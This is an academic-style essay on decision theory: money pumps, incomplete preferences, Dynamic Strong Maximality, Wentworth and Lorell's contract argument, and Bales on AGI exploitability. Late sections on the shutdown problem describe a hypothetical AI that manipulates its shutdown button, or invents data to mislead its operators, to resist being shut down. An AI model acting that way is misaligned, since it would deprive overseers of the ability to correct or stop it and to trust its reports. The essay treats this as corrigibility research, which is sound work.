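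### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalizes the idea of a protective rule and proves theorems about it. Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that such gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. Petersen set out to show that agents with preferential gaps can avoid those strategies.

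Petersen distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, so no forcing money pump works on it. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences merely permit this. The single-souring and single-sweetening pumps both test for opportunism. He calls an agent with both properties invulnerable, though opportunism implies unexploitability.

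Opportunism is a stricter requirement than Gustafsson's, since he doesn't treat every missed gain as irrational. Petersen can adopt it because his decision trees contain only finitely many plans, which rules out endless series of trades.

Petersen's theorems also don't require transitivity. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, is indifferent between tea and cocoa, and can't compare coffee with cocoa. Transitivity would require them to prefer coffee to cocoa. Petersen assumes only Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. The coffee drinker's preferences satisfy this condition. Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when some complete and transitive ranking extends them.

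The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, and that Suzumura consistency is enough. Under his proposed choice rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, then any remaining option it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one. The coffee drinker eliminates tea because it is worse than coffee, then cocoa because it is exactly as good as tea. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. If preferences are transitive, like those of the egg's owner, the second step eliminates nothing new.

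An agent that applies Strong Maximality to one trade at a time can still make both swaps in the single-souring pump. Petersen therefore adds a condition to get Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). Under DSM, the agent considers the plans still available to it and keeps those that Strong Maximality allows. It may then pick any of these that was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point.

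At the second choice in the single-souring pump, Strong Maximality allows both the album and the egg less a dollar. But the egg less a dollar is strictly worse than the egg, which was available at the first choice, so DSM allows only the album. The added condition is a partial tie-break among plans that the agent's preferences already allow, so it never requires the agent to choose against those preferences.

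### Results for different kinds of chooser

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should account for its future choices, so Petersen considers several approaches separately. In the table, a plan is "best" if it is acceptable under Strong Maximality when compared with all the plans available at the start.

| Chooser and rule | When outcomes are certain | When chance is involved |
|---|---|---|
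| Myopic, Strong Maximality | Preferences never compel a sure loss | Not covered |
| Naive, DSM | Reaches only best outcomes | Follows only best plans, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated, Strong Maximality | May miss a best outcome | No guarantee |
| Sophisticated, DSM | Reaches a best outcome | Follows only best feasible plans, even if chances depend on later plans |
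| Resolute | Follows a best plan by construction | The same |

A myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences cannot be forced into a loss. If its preferences require every trade, each trade takes it to something it likes better, so a forced loss would need a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. The precaution pump is not a counterexample, because it doesn't force a myopic owner to pay. A myopic agent may still end up with a loss through trades that its preferences permit but don't require.

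A naive agent looks ahead, picks the plan it likes best and starts on it, but reconsiders at every step. Unless it remembers earlier options, it can make trades that leave it worse off. Gustafsson describes an agent with cyclic preferences that plans to make two trades and stop at B. At B, it accepts a third trade, for a soured version of what it started with, because the unsoured version is no longer an option. A naive owner with a preferential gap could make the same mistake in the single-souring pump by planning to stop at the album and then reconsidering.

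DSM prevents this because the earlier comparison still counts. Petersen proves that a plan the agent finds acceptable now will remain acceptable as the agent carries it out, and that the agent will never come to accept a continuation its earlier self would have rejected. When chance is involved, his proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A dealer who returns with the sweetened egg only if he predicts that the owner will accept it would break this assumption. The same restriction applies to naive agents with complete preferences.

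A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from its last choice. Ordinary backward induction can't proceed if the agent has no preference between the options there, because the agent can't predict which it will choose. Rabinowicz proposed that the agent solve a separate version of the problem for each last choice it might make, then pick its favourite solution.

In the single-souring pump, neither version leads to the egg less a dollar. One version assumes that the owner would keep the album, so the first choice is between the egg and the album, and the owner may take either. The other assumes that the owner would trade the album for the egg less a dollar, so the owner keeps the egg at the start.

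But Petersen proves that this procedure, combined with Strong Maximality alone, doesn't guarantee opportunism in every tree. If the owner can choose only between the album and the egg less a dollar, both are acceptable. If the whole egg is also available, the album is still acceptable but the egg less a dollar is not. Backward induction compares only the options available at each point, so it can allow an option that a comparison with the rest of the tree would rule out. Replacing Strong Maximality with DSM fixes this. The new procedure also works when an event's probability depends on the agent's later plans, as when a predictor decides what to offer an agent by predicting its response.

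A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later comes to prefer something else. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute agents, because they never carry out a plan that they ranked below another at the start.

Choosing a plan in advance can matter even when the agent's preferences settle none of the later choices. Suppose a fair coin decides what the owner will be offered. On heads, it chooses between the egg and the album less a dollar; on tails, it chooses between the album and the egg less a dollar. It has a preferential gap in each case, so it might plan to take the soured item whichever way the coin lands. That plan has an expected value of 7.9 on the mercenary function and 6.4 on the sentimental one, while a plan to take the unsoured item either way has expected values of 8 and 6.5. A resolute owner would reject the worse plan before the toss.

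### Memory and options that have gone

To follow any of these rules, an agent has to keep some record of its earlier options, but the record can be short. An owner who has turned down the egg at several prices only needs to remember the best of those offers, since anything worse than one of the others is also worse than the best. An agent can also choose a good plan at the start and remember only the plan. If it forgets everything, it loses its protection, because its preferences alone don't require it to refuse the second swap.

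The owner could avoid both pumps without any memory by choosing the album whenever its preferences don't determine a choice. But an agent that takes the album over every version of the egg looks much like one that prefers the album.

The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the opposite complaint, that Gustafsson's arguments work only because his agents have no memory. This misreads Decision-Tree Separability. His agents may remember every offer they have refused, and the assumption implies only that those memories have no bearing on whether a choice is rational. The post also objects that an agent in the standard money pump treats each choice as if it were its last. Gustafsson agrees, and doesn't rely on that pump.

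The harder objection is that these rules let an unavailable option affect a present choice. Suppose two owners each hold the album and can exchange it for the egg less a dollar. They have the same preferences and the same options, but the first gave up a whole egg to get the album, while the second has always had it. DSM requires the first owner to keep the album and lets the second do either. Gustafsson would say that the lost egg is a sunk cost and that both owners should view their options the same way.

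Gustafsson also considers forward induction as a possible defence of the rule, where an agent assumes that its past choices were rational and asks what that implies now. If giving up the egg was rational, the owner can't now take the egg less a dollar, since the two swaps together would have been irrational, so it must keep the album. Gustafsson rejects this defence because he sees no reason why the owner should care, at the second choice, whether its first choice was rational.

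The comparison with sunk costs is only partly fair. The usual mistake is to choose a worse option because of a past cost, such as sitting through a dull film because you paid for the ticket. The owner that keeps the album isn't giving up anything it prefers. Its history affects only which of two permissible options it takes, and using history this way prevents a loss. This shows that the rule is harmless, though it doesn't yet show that breaking it would be irrational.

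### Does the case against resolute choice apply?

Gustafsson regards such rules as forms of resolute choice and distinguishes six ways an agent might stick to a plan.

| Approach | What the agent does after adopting a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Follows the plan even if it prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
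| Revision | Changes its preferences to favour the plan | If it has to give up its old preferences to escape, they still seem irrational |
| Constraint | Becomes unable to depart from the plan | People who make plans can still break them |
| Second-order | Acts on a higher-level preference for steadfastness | Its ordinary preferences should already include this |
| Fine-grained | Treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | It is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake |
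| Conservative | Follows the plan unless it prefers not to | It is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from it |

He adds that the revision and constraint approaches change the problem. If the agent can alter its preferences or bind itself at the start, the decision tree should show this as an extra option. Someone could then make that option costly enough to be unattractive, and the original money pump would work again.

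Most of these objections don't apply to a rule that only breaks ties. Thornley's proof shows that the owner never acts against a preference. The owner can still take the egg less a dollar, so it isn't relying on a constraint. The objection to revising preferences would apply if following the rule amounted to acquiring a preference for the album, but the rule itself leaves the gap in the owner's preferences in place. The objection to fine-grained preferences would apply if the owner kept the album because it hated having been exploited, but it can follow the rule without that feeling, just as someone can settle a tie by tossing a coin without caring about coins.

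The Conservative Approach is the closest match to Thornley's policy, which is slightly more permissive because it lets the owner switch from one good plan to another and forbids only choices that would complete certain bad ones. Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach never requires choosing against a preference, and that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required following it. The approach doesn't help Mr. S., whose cyclic preferences compel him to pay, so defending preferential gaps this way doesn't also excuse cycles.

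Gustafsson's objection concerns the fourth offer in the precaution pump, where the owner can keep the egg or take the album less a dollar. Suppose the owner had planned to keep the egg. Its only reason for ruling out the album less a dollar was that it could have had the album without losing the dollar. That reason no longer applies once the album is gone, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the album less a dollar. The same argument applies to Thornley's policy and to DSM.

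How much this weakens the defense depends on what the defender claims for the rule. If rationality requires the owner to follow it, Separability is false and the argument for the precaution rule fails. But the defender has to explain what is wrong with taking the album less a dollar when the owner doesn't prefer the egg. The natural answer is that taking it would complete a dominated plan, but Gustafsson considers that irrelevant by that stage.

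The defender can make the weaker claim that the owner follows the rule as a habit that rationality permits. Gustafsson agrees that this is compatible with Separability, but his argument for the precaution rule still applies. That argument has the awkward consequence that the owner is irrational to refuse the first offer, even if it knows it will lose nothing by refusing.

Gustafsson's objection therefore counts somewhat against the claim that rationality requires the rule, but it doesn't show that an agent following the rule will do worse than it could have done. For predictions about AI agents, we need only the weaker claim that an agent that reliably follows DSM can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences, at least when it knows which trades it might face.

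## The case that agents facing unknown trades will complete their preferences

The rules that protect an agent with preferential gaps work best when it knows which trades are coming, and real agents seldom know this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such an agent can do better by its own preferences if it commits in advance to accept certain trades. Enough of these commitments would complete its preferences. They argue that gaps therefore tend to disappear because the agent gains by closing them, even if nobody tries to exploit it.

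Wentworth once held the opposite view. When every trader in a market can refuse a deal, the market may never trade one particular good for another, in either direction. He argued that nobody could exploit such a market, even though it didn't maximise any utility function. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that he had left out contracts.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell's example has two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and rank the toppings differently.

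| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza, and someone offers a few times to replace it with another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new one, so each has a veto. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those two. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would be happy to go from mushroom to pepperoni by making the two moves together. This matches the single-sweetening pump, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+.

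Before any offers arrive, the friends could sign a contract. John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then ranks every topping, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract can be lopsided. If pepperoni comes up far more often than anchovy, David will often lose his anchovy and seldom gain any. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the friends draw lots when they sign the contract. Each friend gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

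Suppose they start with cheese and receive two offers, each of which is pepperoni with probability 0.6, anchovy with probability 0.2 and mushroom with probability 0.2. The table gives the chance of ending with each topping.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 2.52 | 2.12 |
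| Both give them up | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 2.08 |
| John gives his up; David does so with probability one third | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 2.56 | 2.16 |

David would refuse the simple contract, which costs him 0.04. The randomised one gains each of them 0.04.

If the draw leaves David with his veto, the pair still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni. But every other topping is now above both or below both, so a utility function can give the two the same number. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds generally. If no option has a gap with both a better and a worse version of something, the options can be sorted into groups with no preferences inside them. Anything preferred to one member of a group is then preferred to all of them, so the groups can be numbered in order. As long as some option still has such gaps, another contract would bring a further gain. They conclude that the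 process stops only when the preferences fit a utility function.

They apply the same reasoning to a single agent with several utility functions, which replace John and David. Such an agent could bind itself in advance or alter its own preferences. The argument concerns only how the agent ranks outcomes, so it doesn't show that the agent would also satisfy the independence axiom, which Wentworth said he hadn't looked into much.

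The contract also depends on the friends sharing the same beliefs about future offers. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could then bet against each other. The trades must also have some chance of happening. One reader imagined two people on a desert island, waiting for a boat that can take only one of them. Neither would agree to give up his place, and no later trade could compensate the one who died. Wentworth accepted that an agent may gain nothing by adding a preference about a trade that has no chance of happening, and would then be indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them as they are.

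### A far-sighted designer and a myopic agent

John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. When someone offers them anchovy, John vetoes it without considering that it might lead to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia". They think it fits cases in which a designer, evolution or a machine-learning process shapes the preferences of an agent that later judges each trade without considering the trades that might follow.

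They also suggest a version without myopia, in which each friend values a pizza partly for what they might later trade it for. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth more than its taste alone would justify. Its value falls as time runs out, or if vegetarians turn out to be rare. The friends would therefore need to commit to a policy that responds to such changes, rather than commit to a fixed ranking.

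Thornley, who discussed the essay with its authors online, argued that the veto is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. If the agent looks ahead, it can follow his Caprice Rule, which already makes it trade mushroom for anchovy when it knows that pepperoni will follow. If it doesn't look ahead, it never learns that it could have had pepperoni, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change. The essay's argument then works only if someone else, who does look ahead, makes the commitment for the agent. Thornley found this result interesting but different from the traditional claim that advanced agents will see for themselves that they must maximise expected utility.

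He also doubted that completing the preferences of a myopic agent would help much. Suppose that a designer expects the agent to meet one of two pumps:

- The A+ pump is the single-sweetening pump, so choosing A is part of a dominated strategy.
- The B+ pump is its mirror image. Choosing A leads to an offer of B+, so choosing B is part of a dominated strategy.

If the agent chooses A with probability p in either pump, and the pumps are equally likely, its chance of following a dominated strategy is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. Committing the agent to always choose A, or always B, therefore doesn't change that chance. If the A+ pump has probability 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, the chance is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), and the best commitment, always choosing B, lowers it only to 0.4. A far-sighted agent following the Caprice Rule would reduce the chance to zero in both cases.

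This calculation assumes that the agent chooses A equally often in both pumps. Wentworth and Lorell's agent instead keeps what it has whenever it is undecided. If it enters the A+ pump holding A and the B+ pump holding B, it follows a dominated strategy every time. If the pumps are equally likely, committing it to B would reduce this to half the time. So completion can help a stubborn myopic agent considerably.

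Myopic agents with complete preferences have the same problem. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and A to A-. Trading A for A- leads to A+ with probability 0.6, and otherwise leaves the agent with A-. A myopic agent refuses the trade, although a designer might want it to accept. Whether accepting is wise also depends on how much each outcome is worth. If A+ is worth 11, A is worth 10 and A- is worth nothing, the trade has an expected value of only 6.6, even though it makes a dominated strategy less likely. Thornley concluded that we can learn more from the essay about the value of commitments to myopic agents than about incomplete preferences.

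One reader pointed out that a myopic agent with cyclic preferences wouldn't notice its losses either, yet we expect advanced agents to avoid such cycles because some selection process penalises the losses. This is a fair reply if the question is how AI systems will turn out rather than what they would choose for themselves. Thornley accepted that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid. But the reader also found it odd that a process would remove dominated strategies so thoroughly while leaving the agent myopic, since looking ahead is one of the best ways to avoid such strategies.

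### Offers the agent cannot foresee

Wentworth answered that myopia was not the main problem, because an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth suspected that rules like Thornley's succeed because small decision trees misrepresent the world by giving most trades no chance of happening. He also noticed that in Thornley's counterexamples the agent was indifferent to completing its preferences and never preferred to keep them incomplete.

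Thornley extended the Caprice Rule to uncertain trades by having the agent predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent can swap its egg for an album, after which there is a 50% chance it will be offered the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. If the agent would accept that offer with probability p, the first swap is a lottery that yields the egg plus a dollar with probability 0.5p and the album otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with keeping the egg.

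With p = 1, the lottery is worth 8.05 on the mercenary function and 6.55 on the sentimental one, while the egg is worth 10 and 5. The egg ranks higher on the first function and the lottery on the second, so the owner may choose either. In the pizza example, by contrast, the randomised contract gives both friends a higher expected utility than keeping their vetoes. Two friends who compared whole policies this way would reject the vetoes without first agreeing on a complete ranking.

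A reader objected that keeping the egg is still dominated. If the better egg turns up, the owner who swapped has something better than the egg. If it doesn't, that owner has the album, which is no worse. Thornley replied that a lottery dominates another in the usual sense only if it gives something at least as good in every case and better in some. "No worse" is a weaker condition, because it also covers gaps. An agent that treated the weaker condition as a reason for preference would have cyclic preferences, as a single coin toss can show:

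| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | album | album |
| 2 | album less a dollar | egg plus a dollar |
| 3 | egg | egg |
| 4 | egg less a dollar | album plus a dollar |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, option 2 is better than option 3 on tails, option 3 is better than option 4 on heads, and option 4 is better than option 1 on tails. Each of these pairs has a gap on the other outcome. An agent that refused every option that is worse than another on one outcome, with a gap on the other, would have nothing left to choose. The standard that would force the owner to give up the egg is therefore too strict for any agent with gaps to meet, which makes it a poor independent reason for having no gaps, unless one already thinks gaps are irrational.

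The same reader then designed a money pump in which the agent would pay for the chance to complete its preferences. He dropped the idea after realising that an agent following the Caprice Rule never keeps the ordinary egg when the better one is certain to be available.

Uncertainty about future trades makes the Caprice Rule harder to follow, because the agent needs a model of what it might be offered and may miss gains if the model is wrong. But writing the contract requires much the same information. John and David can't balance their vetoes without knowing how often each topping will come up, and if they guess badly, one of them loses. An agent that knows very little about future trades therefore has no clear reason to expect a commitment to serve it better than the rule.

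### Whether an agent would keep its gaps

As Thornley conceded, an agent may have no reason to avoid completing its preferences, even if it gains nothing by doing so. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist a change that would make it prefer y, because it would then choose what it now likes less. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist. If it comes to prefer x, it will choose x, which is no worse than y by its present preferences.

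This troubled Thornley because his shutdown proposal depends on gaps in the agent's preferences, and an agent that doesn't mind losing them may not keep them. He considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but wouldn't want to rely on that.

He also mentioned Tim L. Williamson's argument that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them. Turning a gap into a preference affects how the agent chooses between other options, and some of those choices may be bad by the agent's current preferences. For example, an owner that settled one gap in favour of money and a similar gap in favour of sentiment might pay a dollar each time and end up with a pair of things that both its functions rank below the pair it gave up.

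Thornley wasn't convinced by the short version of the argument. It gives an agent a reason to be wary of filling the gaps in its preferences one at a time, but much less reason to resist filling them all at once by adopting a single weighted average of its utility functions. Such an average never favours an option that every function ranks lower, so the agent could accept the change without making any choice that it would now strictly disprefer.

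An indifferent agent won't pay to complete its preferences, so it lacks the incentive Wentworth and Lorell describe, but it also won't pay to keep them incomplete. Whether its preferences stay incomplete then depends on its designers, its training and its habits of choice.

### Completion under another name

The protective rules might also complete the agent's preferences without any contract. One reader of the essay suggested that under the Caprice Rule, the agent takes on a new preference, along with anything that follows from it, each time it makes an arbitrary choice. Thornley agreed that this could complete the agent's preferences over time. But the agent would first have to choose among a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

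*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this process trammelling and examines when it occurs under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), Petersen's rule against completing a dominated plan.

| What the agent faces | Does its rule settle any gaps? |
|---|---|
| Choices it foresaw, including those that depend on chance | No, because several plans were acceptable at the start |
| Unforeseen choices among options it already knew about | No |
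| Unforeseen choices that bring new options | Sometimes, within a limit |

For foreseen choices, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument he developed with Eric Chen. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But it could equally well have set off towards the water, so its choice doesn't mean that it preferred hay. Similarly, an agent that carries out one of several acceptable plans may look as if it has a definite ranking, but the ranking describes only the plan it happened to pick.

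He proves two kinds of result about unforeseen choices. If the decision tree grows but the possible outcomes stay the same, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among the outcomes that were initially acceptable. New outcomes can restrict its choice. Suppose the owner gives up the egg for the album, expecting no further trades, and someone then unexpectedly offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. As in the single-souring pump, DSM requires the owner to keep the album, so the owner acts as if they preferred the album to the soured egg.

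Petersen shows that this has a limit when the options fall into classes and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. If the versions of the egg form one class and the versions of the album another, the owner will always be free to choose between the best egg and the best album. With ten classes, an agent would keep at least ten such options, however many choices it had made.

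The limit is fairly narrow. It protects only the best option in each class, which the agent may rarely be offered. An owner that once turned down a very good egg may have to refuse every ordinary egg afterwards whenever the album is available. The result also assumes that the classes never overlap. If adding a million dollars to the egg would make the owner choose it over the album, then the owner can compare the egg plus the money with both the album and the plain egg, but can't compare the album with the plain egg. The options no longer divide into separate classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The assumption suits Thornley's AI proposal better, since he wants the agent to have gaps between any two courses of events in which it runs for different lengths of time.

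Wentworth replied that the argument about foreseen choices defines the problem away, because DSM merely "frontloads all the trammelling". As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought this was true even if the choice of plan wasn't known in advance.

Petersen answered that the set of acceptable plans hasn't shrunk, and that a single choice is little evidence of an agent's preferences. An agent offered A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow, and improving B slightly needn't change that.

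One suggestion, which Thornley thought sounded right, partly reconciles the two views. An agent with gaps in its preferences might act as if, before each game, it randomly chose one of the utility functions that together represent its preferences, then followed that function for the whole game. Wentworth would then be right about how the agent behaves once it has chosen a function, and Petersen would be right that no single function describes the agent across many games.

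Much then depends on how long a game lasts. Suppose that on Monday the owner chooses between the album and the egg less a dollar, and on Tuesday between the egg and the album less a dollar. These are the same two choices as in the earlier coin-toss example. If the values of the two days add up, paying the dollar both times is again worse on both functions than never paying it. An owner that foresees both days will therefore never pay a dollar for the egg on one day and a dollar for the album on the other. An owner that treats the days as separate games might, which would be good evidence of a gap. The further ahead an agent plans, the fewer such signs its rule allows, which favours Wentworth's side for very far-sighted agents.

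But the comparison with a random draw isn't exact. Suppose the owner is also offered a sculpture worth 7.9 on the mercenary function and 6.4 on the sentimental one. Neither the egg nor the album beats it on both, so the Caprice Rule permits it. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has expected values of 8 and 6.5, so no weighting of the two functions makes the sculpture best. The owner behaves like an agent with a randomly drawn function only if it also compares each option with lotteries over the others.

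*Let's look for coherence theorems* uses a game about a hidden whole number to show that an undominated strategy can fail to maximise expected utility even when preferences have no gaps. The player may decline to play, which leaves things as they are, or choose any whole number. Choosing the hidden number loses, and choosing any other number wins. Declining is undominated, because any number might be the hidden one. But declining never maximises expected utility, because whatever probabilities the player assigns, some numbers must be so unlikely to be the hidden one that choosing one of them has higher expected utility. The example needs infinitely many numbers, and the essay leaves open whether anything similar can happen when a game has a fixed maximum length. The example therefore doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's argument, which assumes finitely many outcomes.

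Wentworth focuses on how the agent's choices look from outside. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he considers an AI agent that should pursue its goal without trying to influence whether anyone presses its shutdown button. It should prefer good outcomes to bad ones while it runs, but shouldn't give up anything to make a shutdown more or less likely. This requires a gap between outcomes in which it runs and outcomes in which it is shut down. Wentworth fears that the agent could arrange a shutdown in some cases where it would have achieved little, and prevent one in equally many cases where it could achieve more. The overall chance of a shutdown would stay the same, as the chance of anchovy does in the pizza contract, but the agent would be manipulating the button.

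Thornley conceded in reply that agents that stick to their plans act in money pumps as if they had completed their preferences. He didn't think this would make them resist being shut down, because completion fills gaps in an agent's preferences but doesn't reverse existing ones. He would therefore train the agent to prefer one option to another if it does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for some. Resisting takes time and energy the agent could have used for its task, so he expected it to prefer not to resist. He also thought an agent might reliably keep the album in a money pump without being willing to pay for it elsewhere, in which case it would have only part of a real preference.

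The reply depends on resistance setting the agent back early enough. One reader pointed out that an agent with spare computing time could interfere with the button without giving anything up, and that inventing data to mislead its operators might take less effort than collecting real data. In such cases not resisting would no longer be strictly better, and the agent's choice could again depend on how it had filled the gaps in its preferences.

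## The case that only likely exploitation matters

The writers discussed so far mostly assume that an agent should avoid possible losses, and disagree about whether it needs complete preferences to do so. Others doubt that full protection is worth having. In their view, a weakness that nobody is likely to exploit does little harm, and the effort of removing it might do more good elsewhere.

The philosopher Adam Bales develops this argument in detail in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He examines the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to ours, will behave as if it maximises expected utility. The prediction relies on two premises. The first is that violating any of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms exposes an agent to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second, which Bales calls Avoidance,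 is that AGI won't be exploitable in this way.

The argument for Avoidance is that developers will work hard to make AI systems capable, more capable systems will survive while others are dropped, and AI will help improve later systems. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should make systems less exploitable. Bales agrees that AGI will probably be less exploitable as a result. But he doubts that the pressures will remove every weakness, because he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits.

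### What immunity is worth

Bales's simplest point is that an agent gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that never happens. To pump an agent, someone must know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the necessary trades. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone with access to that mineral can exploit them. Similarly, to pump the egg's owner, a dealer needs an album that the owner can't rank against the egg.

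An agent can also lose out when nobody is trying to exploit it, if unconnected offers arrive in an unlucky order. Bales accepts this, but says it gives the agent reason to be immune only to sequences that are likely to arise naturally.

He next argues that people don't usually take advantage of each other through money pumps. Exploitative employers rely on economic power or, in extreme cases, violence. Fraudsters give their victims false information, so the egg's owner could rank every object in the world and still buy a fake egg. Skilled investors profit from those who know less. An agent with complete and consistent preferences is vulnerable to all of these tactics.

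Rabinowicz defines the exploiter in money-pump arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. This ensures that the agent doesn't lose just because the bookie knows more, but it also makes money pumps a poor model of most real exploitation, in which the exploiter has more information or power than the victim.

Bales concludes that someone determined to exploit an AGI could use another method. How much this reduces the value of immunity to money pumps depends on how easy the other methods are. Fraud and threats are usually illegal, but a money pump can consist entirely of voluntary trades with no false statements. An exploiter who respects the law might therefore have no good substitute for the pump. Bales accepts that immunity has some value if some exploiters wouldn't turn to other methods.

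Bales's discussion of continuity gives another example of a formal weakness that may be hard to exploit. The person who wants a second candy bar but won't accept any risk of death to get it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the payment stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. It isn't a guaranteed loss, since the penny does buy some safety.

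An AGI that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome might have preferences like these. Someone could ask it for £100 in return for a promise of infinite value. But the AGI would have to consider whether the person was lying, and whether the £100 could do more for the same goal elsewhere. Bales thinks it would probably find a better use for the money. So an adversary may have no easy way to profit even from preferences that look absurd in theory.

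### What immunity costs

Bales describes three drawbacks of making an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The first is that the work could go toward other improvements instead. For example, developers worried about an AI system losing money might do better to teach it about financial markets than to remove its last inconsistencies. Bales says this drawback might disappear if developers had enough resources to make every improvement they wanted, but he doubts they will have that much.

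The second drawback is the computation required. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. Some researchers argue that behaving as if one had done the calculation is equally intractable, because an agent that always chose correctly would have solved the same problem. Bales doesn't think this is decisive. An agent can use a coarser description of the world or an approximation, but the coarser description leaves out detail, and getting closer to the ideal takes more computation.

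Completing an agent's preferences also takes effort. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, starts from the principle that agents should avoid spending too much effort on comparisons. He finds that guiding a single decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity. Someone choosing one of ten holidays needs to find one that is no worse than the others, but doesn't need to rank the other nine. But gaps in preferences can also waste time if the agent keeps deliberating over a pair it can't rank. It can avoid this by tossing a coin, provided that it is willing to stop deliberating after the toss.

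The rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences also take effort to follow. The Caprice Rule requires an agent to compare whole sequences of trades, which becomes harder as the sequences get longer. If full immunity to exploitation isn't worth the effort, following the rule in every minor trade may not be either.

Bales's third cost arises when an AGI helps to build its successor. Suppose the AGI has cyclic preferences like those of Mr. S. To give its successor consistent preferences, it must leave out or reverse one of its own, such as the preference for the assistant post over the full professorship. A successor with that preference reversed would pay to move from assistant to full, which the AGI would see as paying to make things worse. This assumes that the AGI cares about the outcome regardless of who brings it about.

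This drawback is much smaller for preferential gaps, which, as Thornley conceded, an agent may not mind losing. If the egg's owner builds a successor that will pay a dollar to swap the album for the egg, the owner doesn't regard the result as worse. Removing gaps still takes effort and computation, but this third drawback mostly concerns cycles.

### Boards, democracies and animals

Bales also points to institutions that face strong competition but seem to have exploitable preferences. One is a company board that decides by majority vote. His example has three directors, whose votes imply these rankings:

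| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a company's three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director has consistent preferences, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. If the company starts with X, a supplier could in principle charge it a fee to move to Z, another to move to Y and a third to return to X. A majority would support every step, although all three directors would rather have kept X and paid nothing.

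A democracy's preferences can form a cycle over time. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Yet companies continue to use majority votes, and democracies survive in competition with other states. Bales infers that being exploitable does companies and democracies little harm, that their ways of deciding have benefits that outweigh the harm, or both.

These examples involve cycles, which are a more serious weakness than preferential gaps because cyclic preferences can require a loss, whereas gaps only permit one. If a company can survive with cycles, it can probably survive with gaps. But survival is poor evidence that a weakness is harmless. A company's competitors may have the same weakness, and its board may have other protections. For example, the directors could notice the supplier's plan and agree to stop voting for the trades. Whoever controls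 the order of votes can also exploit the cycle without charging any fees. If the board first chooses between X and Y and then compares the winner with Z, it ends up with Z. If it first chooses between Y and Z and then compares the winner with X, it ends up with X.

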